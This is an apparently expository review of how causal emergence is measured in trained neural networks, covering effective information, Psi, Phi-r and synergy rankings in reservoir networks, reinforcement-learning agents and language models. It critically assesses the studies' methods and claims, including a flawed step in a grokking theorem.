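A recurrent network, which feeds its activations back into itself at each time step, has a single set of states, but it also receives new input at every step. An experimenter can hold the input fixed, which gives a different transition matrix for each input, or average over inputs. Averaging makes a deterministic network look noisy, so a macro-level description could have higher effective information than the micro-level one. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, fall between recurrent and ordinary feedforward networks. Each layer adds its output to a vector of fixed width, so all layers share a format, but each has its own weights and therefore its own transition matrix.

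The other obstacle is the number of possible groupings. Even six units with 8 bins each have 262,144 joint states, and the number of ways to group those states has about a million digits, so a full search is infeasible.

### Three shortcuts

Hoel's estimate from singular values avoids the search over groupings but still needs the whole transition matrix. With 8 bins per unit, storing the matrix is feasible for six units, at a few hundred gigabytes, but not for ten, which would need about 10¹⁸ entries. The method also estimates the gain in the 2025 score, not in EI.

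For linear systems with noise, Liu and colleagues' formula gives EI directly from the coefficients and the noise, without a table of states. A trained network is nonlinear and has no noise. A researcher could approximate it with a linear system near a typical state and add the noise the formula needs, but how much noise each unit received relative to the others would affect which macro level scored highest.

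The third shortcut trains a neural network to find the macro variables. Wang, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Emergence of Consciousness through Learned Multiscale Neural Dynamics in Mice*, used one such method, Neural Information Squeezer Plus (NIS+), on recordings of mouse brains. It has four trained parts:

- An encoder compresses the micro state into a few macro variables.
- A forward model predicts the next values of those variables.
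- A decoder turns that prediction back into a micro state, which the researchers compare with the real one.
- An inverse model infers the present macro values from the next ones, and training it helps to raise the EI of the forward model.

Wang and colleagues recorded calcium signals from the cortex of five mice, sorted the neurons into 32 clusters, and trained macro models with 1 to 32 variables. EI was highest with a single variable, whether the mice were awake, anaesthetised or recovering. The gain in EI over the 32-variable level was largest in awake mice and smallest under anaesthesia.

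This study uses a neural network to find emergence in mouse data, not in the network itself. A 2025 review, *Emergence*, lists identifying emergence from data as one of the two primary challenges for the causal approach, and NIS+ addresses that challenge. To find causal emergence in a trained network, researchers would have to use recordings of the network's own activations as the data. Even then, they would intervene on the model learned from those activations, so the resulting EI would be only as trustworthy as that model. For the mice, Wang and colleagues report prediction errors smaller than the variance of the data, which means only that the model did better than always guessing the average. They also found much larger errors after shuffling the recordings in time, which is stronger evidence that the model had learned real dynamics.

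### Psi and Phi-r

Both measures that researchers have applied to trained networks come from partial information decomposition. This method divides the information that two sources carry about a target into three kinds. Redundant information is available from either source alone, unique information from only one of them, and synergistic information only from both together. Depth perception is the usual example of synergy, because neither eye provides it alone.

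Fernando Rosas and colleagues proposed Psi in 2020. A researcher chooses a macro variable V, calculated from the micro state, and tests whether V predicts its own next value better than the separate parts do:

Ψ = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(part i now; V next), summed over all parts

A positive Psi is sufficient for emergence in Rosas's theory, but not necessary. The sum that Psi subtracts counts shared information once for every part that carries it. If 500 units all copy the same lasting bit and V is that bit, Psi is 1 − 500 = −499 bits. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) acknowledge that redundancy can make Psi negative even when synergy exists.

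Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, add the double-counted information back in stages. The first stage adds (n − 1) times the information that all n parts share, which brings the copying example to zero. In a simulated flock of ten birds flying in rigid formation, with the centre of the flock as V, this raised Psi from −1.39 to 0.66. In schools of ten real fish, it raised Psi from −0.01 to 0.98. The full correction can change which system looks more emergent, since the rigid flock scored lower than a looser one before it and higher after it.

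The result also depends on the definition of shared information. Sas and colleagues define it as the smallest amount of information that any single part provides, which can count information as shared even when the parts are independent.

Phi-r doesn't require a chosen macro variable. It starts from everything that the present state of two parts, A and B, reveals about their next state. Integrated information decomposition splits this into 16 pieces, according to whether the information is redundant, unique or synergistic now and which of these it becomes at the next step. In Pae (2026), in *Perspective Latents as an Architectural Condition for Causal Emergence*, Phi-r is the sum of nine of these pieces, which works out to

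Φʳ = I(A, B now; A, B next) − I(A now; A next) − I(B now; B next) + R

where R is the information that both parts share now and both still share at the next step.

Four of the nine pieces come from the whole. Rosas's theory uses "causal decoupling" for the piece that runs from the whole to the whole, and "downward causation" for the three that run from the whole to the parts. *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis* (Pigozzi and Levin, 2026) defines Phi-r as the sum of causal decoupling and downward causation. Pae, who adapted their software, also includes the other five pieces, among them information that moves from one part to the other.

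A layer with dozens of units first has to become two parts. Pae's procedure has four steps:

1. Calculate the correlation ρ between each unit's activation now and every other unit's activation one step later, and convert it to information with I = −½ ln(1 − ρ²). This assumes bell-shaped distributions and detects only linear relations.
2. Discard the links that are not statistically significant, and cut the remaining network into two halves along its weakest connections.
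3. Average the standardised activations within each half.
4. Calculate the nine pieces at every time step, add them up, and take the median over time.

The result therefore describes two averaged signals, not the 64 or so units behind them.

These measures behave differently in small systems. In the first two rows of the table, the recordings start from each of the four states equally often, and V is the number of units that are on. The last two rows use the network of two threshold units, and V is whether both units are on. R is the smallest amount of information that either unit carries about either unit's next state.

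| System | Macro EI minus micro EI | Psi | Phi-r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two units that each keep their state | −0.42 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Two units that swap states | −0.42 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Two threshold units, first step from random states | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.5 |
| Two threshold units, all later steps | 0.19 | −0.81 | 0 |

In the first row, Psi is positive although the units never affect each other, because you need to know the states of both units to know how many are on. In the second, Phi-r is high only because each unit copies the other's previous state. The last two rows describe the same mechanism. After the first step, the two threshold units always agree, so their information is entirely redundant and Psi falls by one bit. The EI comparison stays the same because EI is calculated with the units set to random states. The two values of 0.19 in the third row are equal by coincidence.

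Sas and colleagues note that information measures capture statistical dependence rather than causal mechanisms. A network's activity can also be predictable only because its input is. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* splits EI itself into unique and synergistic parts under maximum-entropy interventions. Doing so would avoid this problem, but the studies of trained networks described here don't use the method.

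### A recurrent network that learns to predict

Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a network to predict the next step of a time series. The data came from three-dimensional systems such as the Lorenz attractor, a standard model of chaos. They rotated the data at random into ten dimensions. The network had a reservoir of 500 recurrent units with fixed random connections. A small trainable layer, the bottleneck, compressed the units' activity, and a linear readout predicted the next step from the compressed activity.

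The bottleneck mattered. Without it, the network fitted the training data but failed on new rotations and on systems it had never seen.

To calculate Psi, Rajpal and Goodman treated the 500 reservoir units as the parts and the three main directions of variation in the bottleneck as V. Over 100 epochs, Psi fell, reached a minimum and then rose, while the prediction error fell throughout. Psi was higher on harder versions of the task. Networks whose V predicted its own future well had lower errors. Among networks whose V did this equally well, errors were lower when single units carried less information about V.

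They interpret the fall as memorisation and the rise as generalisation, and link the turning point to grokking, in which a network fits its training data and only much later begins to handle new data. The error curves don't show such a delay. In a follow-up study with the same architecture, *Invariance before structure* (Rajpal and Goodman, 2026), errors fell steadily on the training systems, new rotations and unseen systems.

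The follow-up has better controls. It covers 20 sets of networks, each with 100 reservoir settings, and uses a version of Psi that corrects for redundancy between pairs of units. Psi reached its minimum by about epoch 10 and was halfway through its later rise by about epoch 40. In the control runs, Rajpal and Goodman scrambled the order of the training targets or took them from a different sequence, and Psi still dipped but did not recover. The later rise therefore depends on learning the task, but the early fall does not.

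The same experiment also measured how much information the trained representation contains about the reservoir's settings. This information decreased from the start, and half of the change was complete by about epoch 8. Networks with somewhat different reservoirs were thus arriving at similar representations well before Psi recovered.

Psi rose but stayed below zero throughout, so the representation never met the theory's sufficient condition for emergence. The final gap in Psi between the real and control runs was about 115 nats (natural units of information). Better self-prediction by V can explain very little of that gap, since three independent variables that each have a correlation of 0.9999 with their next value share only about 13 nats with those next values. Most of the gap must come from the other part of the formula, as individual units became less informative about V.

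The reservoir's connections were also fixed, and the bottleneck sent nothing back to it, so the same inputs produced the same activity at every epoch. Training altered only V, the summary that the network extracts from that activity, and V had no causal influence on what the reservoir did next. The rise in Psi shows that the network learned a more self-predictive and more widely distributed summary. It doesn't show that the network's own dynamics became more emergent.

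Rajpal and Goodman found a similar fall and rise in eight rats learning a maze, using recordings from two brain regions. They leave open whether emergence is necessary for generalisation.

### Agents that learn by acting

Pigozzi and Levin studied reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect a reward. They used six environments, ranging from balancing a pendulum to a simplified version of Minecraft, and in each one trained ten agents for every combination of two learning algorithms and two architectures. They tested every agent for ten episodes at each of 21 points in training, a total of 50,400 episodes, and calculated Phi-r for a layer of 64 units.

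They asked whether Phi-r and reward changed in the same direction. They summarised each Phi-r curve with descriptors such as its slope, spread and number of peaks, and reduced these to two dimensions. They then compared the overall movement in that space with the direction that best predicted higher reward. An alignment of 1 means the two directions are the same, and −1 means they are opposite.

| Environment | Alignment with reward |
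|---|---|
| LunarLander | 1.00 |
| Pendulum | 0.99 |
| BipedalWalker | 0.86 |
| Ant | 0.49 |
| Walker2D | 0.35 |
| Crafter | −0.95 |

These scores don't show that Phi-r rises with training, because an agent could get a high score if its Phi-r curve became flatter or less variable as the reward increased. The scores were higher than those for random directions but not significantly different from those for ordinary measures of the layer's activity, such as its entropy or typical size. The step-by-step alignment was close to zero.

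In all six environments, Phi-r from the first 20% of training predicted an agent's final reward better than any single ordinary measure did. Against all the ordinary measures combined, it did worse in four environments, equally well in one and better in one. Adding Phi-r to the combined measures improved the prediction in three environments and made no difference in the other three. Phi-r is therefore a useful summary with some information that the ordinary measures lack. These results don't show that Phi-r drives learning, and Pigozzi and Levin acknowledge that they can't tell whether it does.

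Phi-r could also predict reward partly because it differs between training algorithms. If the prediction model used all 40 agents from an environment together, and one algorithm produced both distinctive Phi-r values and higher reward, Phi-r would predict reward even if it carried no information about individual agents beyond which algorithm trained them.

Pae found that Phi-r falls with training in a different kind of agent. This agent uses active inference, which means it learns by reducing its prediction errors instead of collecting a reward. It moves around a small grid where some zones are noisier than others. It has 16 units that encode its current perception and 12 recurrent units that change slowly and carry its history.

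Pae trained 30 agents and recorded ten episodes from each. Phi-r averaged 1.42 in the slow units and 0.011 in the fast ones. Shuffling the time steps reduced the slow units' value to 0.009, so the measure depends on their behaviour over time. But the slow units averaged 2.98 in untrained agents with random weights, so the architecture alone produced a high Phi-r, and training roughly halved it.

One plausible reason is that the training objective rewards the slow units for changing smoothly. This should make each half of these units better at predicting its own future, and Phi-r subtracts that kind of prediction.

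The composition of Phi-r also changed. The average contribution of causal decoupling rose from −0.51 in untrained agents to 0.12 in trained ones, while downward causation fell from 3.41 to 1.22. Pae argues that learning reorganises Phi-r instead of increasing it, and that its total size is therefore a poor measure of what an agent has learned. Decoupling was positive in 22 of the 30 trained agents and 9 of the 30 untrained ones, so the sign change is less uniform than the averages suggest. Pae also notes that the design can't separate the effect of this particular architecture from that of learned recurrence in general.

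### Language models

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, looked for synergy between the components of language models. They mostly measured attention heads, which let a model draw on earlier parts of a text. While a model wrote 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), they recorded the length of each head's output vector at every token. They applied integrated information decomposition to every pair of heads and ranked the heads from most redundant to most synergistic.

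In Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, heads in the middle layers ranked as synergistic and those in the early and late layers as redundant. The same pattern appeared in DeepSeek V2 Lite, where the researchers measured experts (specialised sub-networks) instead of heads. In checkpoints of Pythia-1B, the pattern was absent at the start of training and developed gradually.

Unlike the studies of Psi and Phi-r, this one included interventions on the trained network. Switching off heads in order from most to least synergistic changed a model's output more than switching them off in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads also lowered scores on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, more than adding noise to redundant or random heads. Separately, the researchers continued training only half the heads of a small Qwen model. Training the synergistic half gave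 the best results with reinforcement learning, but the choice of heads made no significant difference with supervised training on worked solutions.

Riedl and Rosas conclude that the synergistic core is causally necessary for abilities that require integration. The experiments show that the heads in this core matter, but not that they matter because of their synergy. These heads are concentrated in the middle layers, while the random comparison heads come from anywhere in the model, and middle layers might be more important for another reason. Comparing synergistic and redundant heads from the same layer would test this.

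The ranking is also relative, so some heads will always rank as the most synergistic, however little synergy there is. It covers only pairs of heads, and Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that a single number per head discards most of what the head computes. They also left out the multilayer perceptrons, which hold a large share of a transformer's weights. The definition of redundancy is also unclear. Riedl and Rosas describe it as the smaller of the two heads' total information, while the original paper's formula takes the minimum separately for each outcome. The choice affects the synergy values, because synergy is what remains after subtracting redundancy and the other components.

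An earlier measure compares a whole text with its separate tokens. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Semantic Emergence in Language Models*, defined "information emergence" at a given layer as

E = I(last token's vector in this layer; its vector in the next) − average of the same quantity for each token processed alone

They estimated it with a separate neural network in models of up to about 3 billion parameters. It rose with each additional token in natural text, but in comma-separated lists of countries it rose only when a new country appeared. They interpreted a higher value as a better grasp of meaning.

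The same pattern could arise simply because longer lists have more possible versions. Chen and colleagues built their lists from 25 countries, so a single country has only 25 possible vectors and can carry at most 4.6 bits. Lists of two, three and four different countries have 600, 13,800 and 303,600 possible versions, which allows up to 18.2 bits for four countries. Adding a comma does not increase the number of versions. The measure could therefore rise with each country even in a model that understood nothing, as long as its vectors kept the lists distinct.

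Riedl and Rosas also report an experiment by Riedl on groups of ten language-model agents. Each agent proposed a whole number, and the group tried to make the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. With the group's error as the macro variable V, Psi was above zero after a correction for chance. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted whether a group succeeded, but the combination did. Unlike in the reservoir, the macro variable can affect the parts, through the feedback that every agent receives. However, the emergence is between models, not inside one.

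### Grokking, and a theorem in place of a measurement

In 2024, Clauw and colleagues tracked synergy and redundancy between neurons in networks that grok. They identified distinct phases before the networks suddenly improved on new data, and attributed the improvement to synergistic interactions between neurons. Their study used recorded activity, as did the later work with Psi.

*Emergence via Phase Transitions* (Truong, 2026) describes training as a competition between mechanisms, such as one that memorises examples and one that computes the general rule. In this account, a single mechanism survives once an "energy budget" falls below a threshold. Truong then states a theorem that the resulting macro level has a strictly higher EI than the micro level.

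In 111 experiments, Truong trained small transformers to add numbers modulo a prime and recorded their accuracy, weight size and gradient size, but did not measure EI. Among the 89 networks in the main set that grokked, the total size of the weights peaked before grokking in 92% of cases, with a median lead of 1,050 steps. This peak may be a useful warning sign of grokking, but it is not evidence about EI.

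The theorem doesn't fill the gap, because it assumes that EI doesn't fall. Before the threshold, several mechanisms compete, and Truong treats the choice between them as noise, which lowers EI. Afterwards the one remaining mechanism is deterministic, so its EI equals the entropy of its output. Truong assumes that this entropy is at least as high as the earlier mutual information between input and output, which is the micro level's EI, and only conjectures that this holds for real networks. Truong then infers that EI strictly rises because the earlier noise was greater than zero. This doesn't follow, since a loss of output entropy of exactly the same size would cancel the gain.

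### Do the studies measure the same thing?

Their results don't point in one direction:

| Study | Measure | What happened during training |
|---|---|---|
| Rajpal and Goodman | Psi of a learned summary of 500 fixed units | Fell, then rose |
| Pigozzi and Levin | Phi-r of a 64-unit layer | Changes aligned with reward in five of six environments |
| Pae | Phi-r of 12 recurrent units | Lower in trained than in untrained agents |
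| Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues | Synergy rank of attention heads | Synergy became concentrated in the middle layers |

These findings don't necessarily contradict each other, because they concern different quantities. Psi depends on the chosen summary, Phi-r depends on a division into two halves, and the ranking of heads depends on comparisons with other heads in the same model. Even the two studies that use Phi-r are hard to compare. Pae interprets Pigozzi and Levin as finding that Phi-r grows with training, but their alignment scores don't establish that.

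The meaning of a time step also varies. It is one step of a chaotic system for the reservoir, one action for an agent and one token for a language model. In each case, the network's activity reflects regularities in the input as well as in the network itself. This is clearest in Pigozzi and Levin's feedforward agents. They have no memory, so their activity at one step can affect their activity at the next only through the action they take and the situation that follows. Phi-r for such an agent describes the loop between agent and environment, and a more predictable environment could change Phi-r even if the weights stayed the same. Pigozzi and Levin found no significant difference in alignment between these agents and recurrent ones, which suggests that much of what they measured may come from that loop.
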